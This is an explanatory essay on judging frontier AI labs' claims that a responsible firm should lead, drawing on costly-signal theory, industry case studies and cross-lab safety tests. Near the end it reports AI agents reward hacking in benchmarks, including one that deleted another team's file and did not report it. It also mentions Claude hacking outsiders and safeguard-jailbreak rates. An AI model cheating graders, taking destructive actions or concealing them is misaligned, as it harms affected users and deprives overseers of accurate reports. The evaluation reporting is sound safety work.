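# How to judge an AI lab's claim that a responsible firm should lead

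## What the stewardship claim says and who makes it

Some of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence also warn that it could end in disaster. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, told investors in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It justifies building AI anyway with a stewardship claim, which is a firm's claim that a dangerous industry is safer because the firm is responsible and is among the industry's leaders. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously or to control such a powerful technology. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning companies that train AI models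 at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can reduce the risk from everyone's AI, not only its own, so that the total risk is lower than if the company did not exist. Other firms can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match them, and its published risk analyses help society monitor the industry. Amodei calls this strategy a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) describes it as a middle way between building too fast and not building at all. He thinks not building would deprive people of the benefits or simply leave AI to authoritarian powers.

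Amodei describes hiring in more detail than any other mechanism. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He names no practice and no company, so he explains how the race to the top could work but doesn't show how strong it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, likes the dynamic, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever Anthropic prizes, which may give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

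Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but quite a few people have understood it that way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, as Fortune (2026) reported. The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), says Amodei is convinced that human survival depends on his company building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before less responsible competitors do. Anthropic has itself encouraged this reading by commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, included in a list of complaints. Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, according to *Anthropic Versus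 Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The two versions call for different evidence. A firm that leads by example does not have to win, and the evidence of its success would be what its rivals do. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. If the firm must instead get there first, it gains nothing by coming a close second, and outsiders would learn whether it was right only after the fact. Amodei's own account falls between the two, because he grants that the strategy works best for the leading company. He also grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which is a drawback to weigh against any benefit the firm brings.

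### The premises

The stewardship claim compares the actual world with one in which the firm does not exist, which nobody can observe. But the claim rests on premises that people can examine one at a time.

| Premise | What would count against it | Condition that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build the technology anyway | Other builders would slow down or stop, or governments could make them | None of the five |
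| This firm is safer than those who would otherwise lead | Its models carry as much risk as rivals' comparable models | A verifiable safety margin over rivals |
| Its practices spread | Rivals ignore them, or copy the name without the substance | Standards that rivals adopt |
| Its income does not decide its choices | Its safety commitments give way when they would cost sales | Income that does not depend on the hazard |
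| It would stop if the danger proved too great | It has no clear rule for stopping, or drops the rule when it starts to bind | Credible willingness to exit |
| Outsiders can confirm all this | The only assessors are ones the firm controls | External verification |

No condition covers the premise that someone will build the technology anyway, because that premise is about everybody else. If it is false, the careful firm is only one more source of danger. In an older wording, which the forum commenter kouteiheika quoted in 2025, Anthropic called its position a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede the ground.

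A lab's safety margin is how much less risk it creates than its rivals do for comparable models and uses. Without comparable models, a lab may look safe merely because its models are too weak to do much harm. Standards transfer occurs when one firm starts a practice and its rivals adopt it in substance, not only in name. If rivals copied everything a careful firm did, its margin would disappear, so a narrow margin could mean that the firm had changed the industry or that it had never been different. To tell which, one needs to know who adopted a practice first and whether that led the others to adopt it.

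The firm's own opinion of its rivals is poor evidence for this claim. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the summer of 2026, explains why in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Much of Anthropic's case for advancing frontier AI is that it does not trust others to lead. The more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own speed, so the company has an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals. That pessimism might still be correct, but an outsider would want to hear it from someone whose life's work did not depend on it.

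Hazard-dependent revenue is income the firm would lose if it stopped the activity that creates the danger. Exit means stopping or leaving that activity, not just delaying a model or release. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what would convince it, and the company would decide for itself whether that was true.

Labs put some of their intentions in writing through safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example from September 2026. The company judged that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each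 step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A framework is more than a slogan because readers can compare the lab's conduct with it, although the lab can also rewrite it.

A risk report is a lab's own published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic issues such reports with some passages removed. Because a lab has an interest in what its report concludes, the last premise, external verification, matters a great deal. It requires checking by people the firm does not control, who can see the evidence and publish what they find. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access approaching that of an employee. Dave Karpf, a critic who has written about technology executives for years, doubts in *Who Should Pace the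 Frontier?* (2026) that they will stay independent. He argues that the government places bank supervisors inside banks, whereas an embedded evaluator is invited by the firm, earns a fraction of what its employees earn, and will sooner or later apply for a job there.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. They do not have to put that purpose first, and how much the requirement restrains them depends partly on who holds which class of shares.

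### Which labs make the claim

OpenAI made a stewardship claim before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 charter, it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence effectively how the technology turned out, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It now takes a different position. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue that AI should maximize human empowerment, that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They want shared rules because a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. This argument supports having several strong labs under common limits, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI being more responsible than the others.

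It also rests on a different idea of the danger. If the danger is one organization having too much power, then a careful company that pulls far ahead is part of the problem. The labs also disagree about how much people should eventually hand over to AI. A few days before OpenAI's post, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that leaders of rival companies objected to Anthropic's view in a dispute over whether humans should willingly step aside and let AI run things. There is therefore no single agreed standard of "responsible" for ranking the labs.

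Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within limits and serve people. These are promises about how the company will behave and what it will make. Neither promise depends on the company making the industry as a whole safer, so evidence that it doesn't would not refute them.

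Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, comes closer. At its launch, the founders said they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and would advance its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They also said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. This is the kind of stewardship claim that Amodei disowns, because the benefit comes from the right people succeeding, whether or not rivals learn anything from them.

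Anthropic is the only one of these companies whose present case needs every premise in the table. Its critics make a similar point. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing to build superintelligence but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

### The case against

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published that statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories object to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They say Anthropic warns that this could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to get there first. They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic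 "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good.

The signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists. Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to slow AI down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up, both signed. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a separate statement by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who said that the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

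The coalition's breadth is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous cannot all have the same reason for calling a company unsafe. Some of them also run AI companies of their own. The specific charges are stronger evidence. One is that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from the RSP in February 2026. Amodei does not deny the change and, in Mowshowitz's summary, replies that the company needed the flexibility. Still, the signatories and the stewardship claim could both be right, because the signatories call Anthropic "not safe" but nowhere say that the industry would be safer without it.

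Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, makes an argument that is harder to set aside because he grants the labs most of what they say. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he takes up their usual excuse that they cannot stop the race to build AI but can race more safely than their competitors. He says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you would do it more safely than the next firm. But he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also takes on an even greater one, to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it.

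By this argument, a firm that builds a dangerous technology only because others will build it has a duty to try harder than anyone to make that untrue. Amodei could answer that he is trying, since he has called for federal law on testing, outside audits and limits on the pace of development, and for coordination with China. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", and a firm that thinks a pause is undesirable is not building AI only because others will. Nobody fully meets the standard of doing "everything in your power", but outsiders can check whether a firm meets a milder version by using its money and influence to make restraint possible for everyone.

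### Three separate questions

Much of the quarrel comes from people answering different questions. One is whether the claim is credible, meaning whether the available evidence gives an outsider good reason to believe it. Sincerity does not settle this. Karpf thinks that Amodei believes what he says, but still thinks it a mistake to let his industry shape its own regulation. Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly made sacrifices for its principles, most recently by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He is appealing to what economists call a costly signal, an act that a sincere firm is willing to take and an insincere one would avoid. Mowshowitz accepts that the company's choices involved substantial sacrifices, but suspects that other considerations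 compelled several of them, in which case an insincere firm might have done the same.

The claim can be false even if the firm is honest, well run and open to inspection, because the firm could still raise the total risk by making everyone move faster. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its sacrifices but no longer feels confident that the world is better off because the company exists. Conversely, CA23, a pseudonymous author who calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

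A separate question is whether the claim, if true, would justify building the technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent without the firm and 15 percent with it. The stewardship claim would then be true, but the firm would still be helping to impose a 15 percent risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection when he calls Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, because pulling rivals up to a standard is little comfort if the standard is too low. Besides the stewardship claim, Amodei appeals to the diseases AI could cure and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. Those are serious arguments, but they are about medicine and geopolitics, so Anthropic's good conduct can't show that they are right.

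## What counts as evidence, and what past cases can teach

A company gains by saying it puts safety first, because recruits, customers and regulators will trust it more. It gains just as much if it actually puts growth first, so the claim does little to help an outsider tell the two kinds of company apart. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the moderator, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would say Anthropic's talk of its mission was "all marketing", and asked for specific examples of how the mission shaped the company's products and strategy. The request was sensible, but some examples are much better evidence than others.

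### Costly signals and binding commitments

The economist Michael Spence worked out why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can see only how much education each has. An amount of education E costs the less productive workers E and the more productive workers half of E. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least that much education and 1 to everyone else. Getting it then raises a worker's pay by 1, so the less productive workers won't bother if E is more than 1, and the more productive workers will if E is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

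The same reasoning applies to a firm that wants outsiders to believe it is sincere, meaning that it would put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. An act separates sincere firms from insincere ones when

cost to a sincere firm < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere firm.

If both kinds of firm would lose less by the act than they would gain from being believed, both will do it and outsiders will learn nothing. Neither will do it if both would lose more than they would gain.

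A large expense by itself proves little about a firm's sincerity. A six-week delay may lose a sincere firm and an insincere one the same sales. Outsiders can learn something from the delay only if it burdens the sincere firm less in some other way, perhaps because that firm values the safety work it does in those six weeks. Some acts also hurt an insincere firm more because they expose it. For example, letting inspectors look at everything is only a nuisance to a firm with nothing to hide.

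The condition also becomes harder to meet as a company grows, because the company gains more from being believed. In September 2026, Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. A sacrifice that would have been convincing from a small start-up may be an ordinary marketing expense for a company in that position.

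Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a commitment persuades others only if it is hard to revoke and they can see that it is. He remarked that a corporation's "right" to be sued is valuable because it gives the corporation the power to make a promise. A costly signal helps outsiders judge what kind of firm they are dealing with now, but a binding commitment changes what the firm can do, so it is useful even if they have misjudged the firm or someone worse takes it over. A safety framework that can be rewritten by the firm that wrote it is a weak commitment by this standard, although rewriting it in public causes some embarrassment.

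Researchers have applied both ideas to AI. Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, argued that published principles are not enough to hold developers to account. They wanted developers to make claims specific enough for evidence to refute, and they proposed ways to supply the evidence, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and shared records of incidents. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, sorted costly signals into four kinds:

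- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be costly to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying up front, with no way to get the money back.
- **Installment costs:** taking on a cost that continues into the future, such as refusing a group of customers year after year.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something whose cost the firm can offset later, depending on what it does.

One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similarly capable. They took this as a sign that Anthropic would avoid a frantic, corner-cutting race. But such a decision should be judged by what the firm expected to give up when it made it. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone knew how much a popular chatbot would be worth, so Anthropic may have given up more than it realized.

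### How much an act should change your mind

Imagine 200 firms, half of them sincere. If 90 of the sincere firms and 60 of the insincere ones publish a safety report, then 90 of the 150 firms that publish are sincere. Learning that a firm has published a report should therefore raise your confidence in its sincerity only from 50 percent to 60 percent.

Now suppose that 70 of the sincere firms and 10 of the insincere ones let outside inspectors publish whatever they find. Of these 80 firms, 70 are sincere, so your confidence should rise to 87.5 percent. Fewer sincere firms do this than publish reports, but it is much better evidence because so few insincere firms do it.

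A firm's failure to do something common is stronger evidence than its doing it. Of the 50 firms that publish no safety report, only 10 are sincere, so a missing report should lower your confidence from 50 to 20 percent. Nate Soares, posting as So8res, makes this kind of argument about a September 2026 interview. He says that Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and that Amodei changed the subject. A plain answer is easy to give, so it would be surprising if a sincere person didn't give one. Anthropic does warn investors of existential risk in its prospectus, but this is weak evidence of sincerity, because even an insincere company could be sued for hiding a known risk.

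The conclusion also depends on how likely you thought sincerity was beforehand, so two reasonable people can agree about what an act shows and still disagree about the company. A skeptic who thinks that only 20 of the 200 firms are sincere would expect 14 of those 20 to accept free inspection, along with 18 of the 180 insincere firms. Seeing a firm accept would then raise the skeptic's estimate that it is sincere from 10 percent to about 44 percent.

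Evidence can also add up. If a firm did nine independent things, each as informative as the safety report, your confidence should rise from 50 percent to over 97 percent. But such actions are rarely independent. If the firm did all nine to impress safety-minded recruits, the ninth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A long list of good deeds is convincing only if no single selfish motive explains most of it.

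Nobody knows the percentages for AI companies, and there are too few companies to estimate them. The best available substitute is to see what rivals with similar commercial interests did in the same situation. If they did the same thing as the lab, self-interest probably explains the lab's choice.

### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's replies

In October 2026, both sides of this argument set out their evidence in public. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that a leaked draft of a federal AI bill had put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics by offering to revise parts of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had missed the draft's central problem. So did Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the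 advocacy group Encode AI, who listed nine criticisms of the company's recent conduct. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

Four of Calvin's criticisms, as Mowshowitz lists them, are about speed. Anthropic has its own chip design team, has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, has Claude "leading" 26 percent of its AI development tasks, and uses huge amounts of computing power to speed up its own research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his September call to slow the frontier. An insincere firm would do all four, but so would a sincere firm that thought, as Amodei does, that its example counts most at the frontier. They are therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's sincerity.

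The deals are more useful as evidence of which version of the stewardship claim Anthropic is acting on. CA23 ignores the company's words and infers a "revealed strategy" from its conduct: racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead for safety research. A company with that plan would want all the chips it could get, and it could be entirely sincere. Amodei's point about timing explains why Anthropic signed the deals, but how it uses the computing power from now on will be better evidence.

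Two criticisms of Anthropic are that it dropped its pause commitments from the RSP and that it wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework. Calvin said the framework had no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes by saying the company needed flexibility. An insincere firm would have gladly made these changes, but a sincere one might have too if it had found the old rules unworkable. Schelling, however, said a firm must give up flexibility if it wants others to rely on its promises. Amodei may be right that the company needed it, but outsiders now have less to rely on.

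The last three are a letter to Congress, the remark about safety from second place, and the draft bill. The letter blamed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked it back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled all three better and took responsibility. Mowshowitz's impression is that Amodei does not think a company should aim for zero mistakes, which is fair up to a point.

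All three mistakes favoured Anthropic. Honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way, so three in the same direction look like self-interest. However, Calvin was choosing examples for a criticism, and he had no reason to include times when the company was too hard on itself. The bill is the most serious of the three, because a law would bind everyone for years. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that Anthropic had long justified leading in AI partly by the influence it would gain in Washington. If that influence is part of the reason for building dangerous technology, it matters a great deal what the company uses it to ask for.

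### Amodei's nine costly decisions

Amodei acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his examples. The table lists a possible motive for each, along with a reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation.

| Amodei's example | Why an insincere firm might do the same | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law | A large lab can afford the paperwork more easily than a small rival | Regulation was unpopular, and Anthropic argued for a stronger law |
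| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | To avoid blame for an attack | Rivals use the strictness to win customers |
| Holding its Mythos models back from general release | To avoid blame for a wave of hacking | It probably lost much of a lead of several months |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Essays are cheap, and this one might shape the rules | It annoyed powerful people in Washington |
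| The clash with the Pentagon | To impress staff and customers | A government can punish a company that defies it |
| Supporting export controls | They hold back Chinese competitors | OpenAI has the same competitors and stopped supporting them |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | To please Washington and make its models harder to copy | It loses sales for as long as the policy lasts |
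| Long reports on its models and their risks | The company chooses what goes in them | Critics can use what they disclose |
| Giving 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund | Good publicity around the time of a share sale | Stock is expensive to give away |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is among the strongest pieces of evidence. The company had set red lines for the military's use of Claude, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, pressed it to give way. Platformer argued that if it did, nothing would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to build the kind of systems Anthropic's founders had wanted to prevent, including tools for domestic surveillance. A firm that cared only about revenue would normally try to keep such a customer happy, so the dispute is good evidence that Anthropic has principles. But because it was about surveillance and state power, it is much weaker evidence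 that Anthropic's models are less likely than a rival's to cause a catastrophe.

The stock donation has the same problem. It shows generosity, but the biological safeguards and the Mythos delay are more relevant because each directly reduced a danger from Anthropic's own models. The safeguards are especially informative because the company keeps them even though they sometimes block legitimate biologists. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are.

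The items about regulation are harder to interpret. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because AI moves much faster than they do. David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending the rules to its own advantage. These attacks show that backing regulation did Anthropic some political harm, but if the charge of regulatory capture is right, the company had a selfish reason to back it anyway.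 Better evidence is whether Anthropic asks for rules that would constrain Anthropic itself. Its push for a stronger SB 53 counts in its favour, and the draft bill counts against it.

Another decision, not among the nine, can be compared directly with what rivals did. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Refusing protected Anthropic's business, since such models are a cheaper alternative to its own. But Google and OpenAI signed even though they depend on the same kind of business. So commercial interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's choice, unless its rivals had some other reason to sign, such as staying on good terms with Nvidia, which makes their chips.

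If Mowshowitz is right that circumstances forced several of the nine decisions, those decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. He doubts that any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thinks the public cannot always see what forced Anthropic to act as it did, so outsiders will struggle to know which decisions to discount.

Amodei says his list far outweighs Calvin's. It probably does as evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, because Calvin's four items about speed fit a sincere company as well as an insincere one. But Calvin's two items about commitments concern what Anthropic will do later, under more pressure and perhaps under other leaders. On that question, past sacrifices are a poor substitute for a promise the company cannot easily take back.

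### What other industries can add

A sincere company can still be wrong about its effect on the world. Past cases from other dangerous industries, in which firms promised to behave responsibly or to police themselves, can help us judge whether it is. For each of the ten cases below, we can ask what an outsider would have needed to know at the time to tell whether the promise was any good. The answers fall under the five conditions.

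| Case | What happened | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| BP | It presented itself as the greener oil company, then had a deadly refinery explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 | Safety margin |
| Volvo | It let rivals use its 1959 design for a three-point seat belt, which became standard | Standards that rivals adopt |
| Responsible Care | US chemical companies adopted a shared safety code after the Bhopal disaster, but early members cut pollution no faster than other firms | Standards that rivals adopt |
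| Smith & Wesson | It agreed to gun safety measures with the US government in 2000, faced a boycott, and found that other big gun makers would not follow | Standards that rivals adopt |
| Philip Morris International | It says it wants to replace cigarettes, which still brought in most of its revenue in 2025 | Income |
| DuPont | It announced in 1988 that it would phase out its ozone-destroying chemicals, a small part of its sales | Income and exit |
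| CVS | The pharmacy chain stopped selling tobacco in 2014, giving up about $2 billion a year in sales | Exit |
| Tobacco Industry Research Committee | Cigarette makers set it up in 1954 to study the health effects of smoking and kept control of it | External verification |
| Boeing | Its own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed twice | External verification |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | US nuclear operators founded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants | External verification |

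Comparisons between the cases matter more than any single case. Volvo and Smith & Wesson each moved first on safety, and the two cases differed mainly in what rivals did next. The condition on standards is therefore about how rivals respond, however admirable the first firm was. The cigarette makers' committee, Boeing and the nuclear institute all had experts doing the checking, but they differed in whom the experts answered to and what happened when the experts found a problem.

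DuPont and CVS also show how a costly signal differs from a believable promise. Neither company depended on the product it gave up, so each could afford to quit, and quitting is only weak evidence of its virtue. But for the same reason, an outsider could expect the company to keep its word. A firm that would have to destroy itself to stop may sincerely promise to do so, but it is unlikely to keep that promise.

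### The limits of these cases

Ten cases are a small, non-random sample. BP and Boeing are well-known cases because people died. A company that made similar promises and had no disaster would probably never become a case study, so we cannot use the list to estimate how often stewardship claims turn out to be false. We also cannot rule out that many firms failed some of the five conditions and did no harm.

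Hindsight makes the failures look more predictable than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investor who listened to BP's executives in 2000 didn't know about Deepwater Horizon, as readers today do, and may have had decent reasons to believe them.

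The biggest difference is that people could already measure the harms in most of these industries. They could count road deaths before and after seat belts, and measure the ozone layer. AI has already caused some measurable harm, but the catastrophes that the labs warn about have not happened. We would expect no catastrophe so far if the labs are careful, but also if their models have not been capable enough to cause one.

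Outsiders therefore have to judge the labs mostly by their precautions. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, what safeguards they add and how they test them, and whether they will hold the model back when something looks wrong. These are reasonable things to check, but the oil company BP's experience shows the danger of relying on them. Before the 2005 explosion, BP took a decline in its rate of injuries to individual workers as a sign that its refineries were safe. The figures were real, but they measured accidents such as falls, and a low rate of falls is weak evidence that a refinery won't explode.

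The five conditions work best as a list of ways such claims have gone wrong before. A lab that fails one has a known problem to answer for. It would deserve more trust if it met all five, but AI could still go wrong in a way that cars, cigarettes and nuclear plants never did.

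## Is the lab measurably safer than its rivals?

In the early 2000s, many people thought of BP as the responsible oil company. Its chief executive, John Browne, had broken with the industry in 1997 by calling for action on climate change, and in 2000 BP began advertising itself as "Beyond Petroleum". On 23 March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180 others.

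James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led a panel that examined BP's five American refineries. In January 2007, the panel reported serious weaknesses at all five in process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The findings showed that BP was less safe than its image suggested. But because the panel had looked only at BP, it could not show that BP was less safe than its competitors, and it warned that it did not think such problems were limited to BP.

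The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, made that comparison in *Renegade Refiner* (2010). After Texas City, federal workplace inspectors began checking refineries across the country, and the journalists counted the violations inspectors cited between June 2007 and February 2010. BP accounted for 829 of the 851 "willful" violations, or 97 percent, while Sunoco and ConocoPhillips had eight each. Inspectors call a violation willful when an employer knowingly breaks the rules or is plainly indifferent to workers' safety.

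The 97 percent figure probably exaggerates how much more dangerous BP was. All of its violations came from two refineries, inspectors had special reason to watch Texas City, and in the worst cases they can count every instance of the same fault separately. Still, it is hard to explain a gap of 829 violations to eight that way. BP had earned its reputation mostly through its views on climate change, which didn't show what condition its refineries were in. Judging that required comparing them with other companies' refineries, and nobody could do so properly until an explosion had prompted the inspections.

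### What to compare

A claim that one AI lab is safer than another is worth believing if an independent tester has run the same test, for the same hazard, on models of similar capability. A lab's models might be better than a rival's at refusing to help with biological weapons but worse at following instructions honestly, so there may be no single answer to which lab is safer. Labs also write their own tests, so a failure rate of 2 percent on one lab's test may be no better than 5 percent on another's.

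The margin could lie in any of four places:

- **Model behaviour** is what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it cheats, lies or goes beyond its instructions.
- **Misuse safeguards** make it harder for people to get dangerous help from a model.
- **Security** keeps outsiders from stealing a model and keeps a model inside the systems where the lab is testing it.
- **Internal practice** covers how carefully a lab tests, monitors and limits the models its own staff use, often long before the public sees them.

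Outsiders can test behaviour and safeguards on any released model. They can learn little about security or internal practice unless the lab tells them.

### Identical tests on several labs' models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, opened a public record of its results in December 2026. Its researchers write the tests, keep the questions private so that labs can't train on them, and run each new model through them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes these results for three models that came out within two days of each other in November:

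| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The last column measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent fools whatever is scoring its work instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated the least. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the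 time.

Results vary widely between models, even within one lab. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. A company could make its lead look large by comparing its best model with a rival's cheapest. AI labs have also sponsored some of Gray Swan's public contests, which gives it some ties to the companies it ranks, although the fixed private tests make favouritism harder.

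In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested four labs' models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300. All four companies have an obvious interest in preventing such attacks, so unfamiliarity with the hazard is unlikely to explain the difference.

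Anthropic and OpenAI did better than Google on both sets of tests, and xAI's safeguards failed where theirs held. Neither set shows Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The stewardship claim therefore depends on who would lead in Anthropic's place. The safeguards test supports the claim if the alternative is xAI, but if it is OpenAI, these results give no reason to think that the models on sale would be more dangerous. Anthropic's example may have helped to narrow the gap between the two companies.

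Any measured safety margin between labs also needs a date, because a model's behavior can change. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, now repeatedly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology questions sorted by risk. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly steady results over a month, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. A test that counted only refusals of dangerous questions would have missed this change, and it would give a perfect score to a model that refused to discuss biology.

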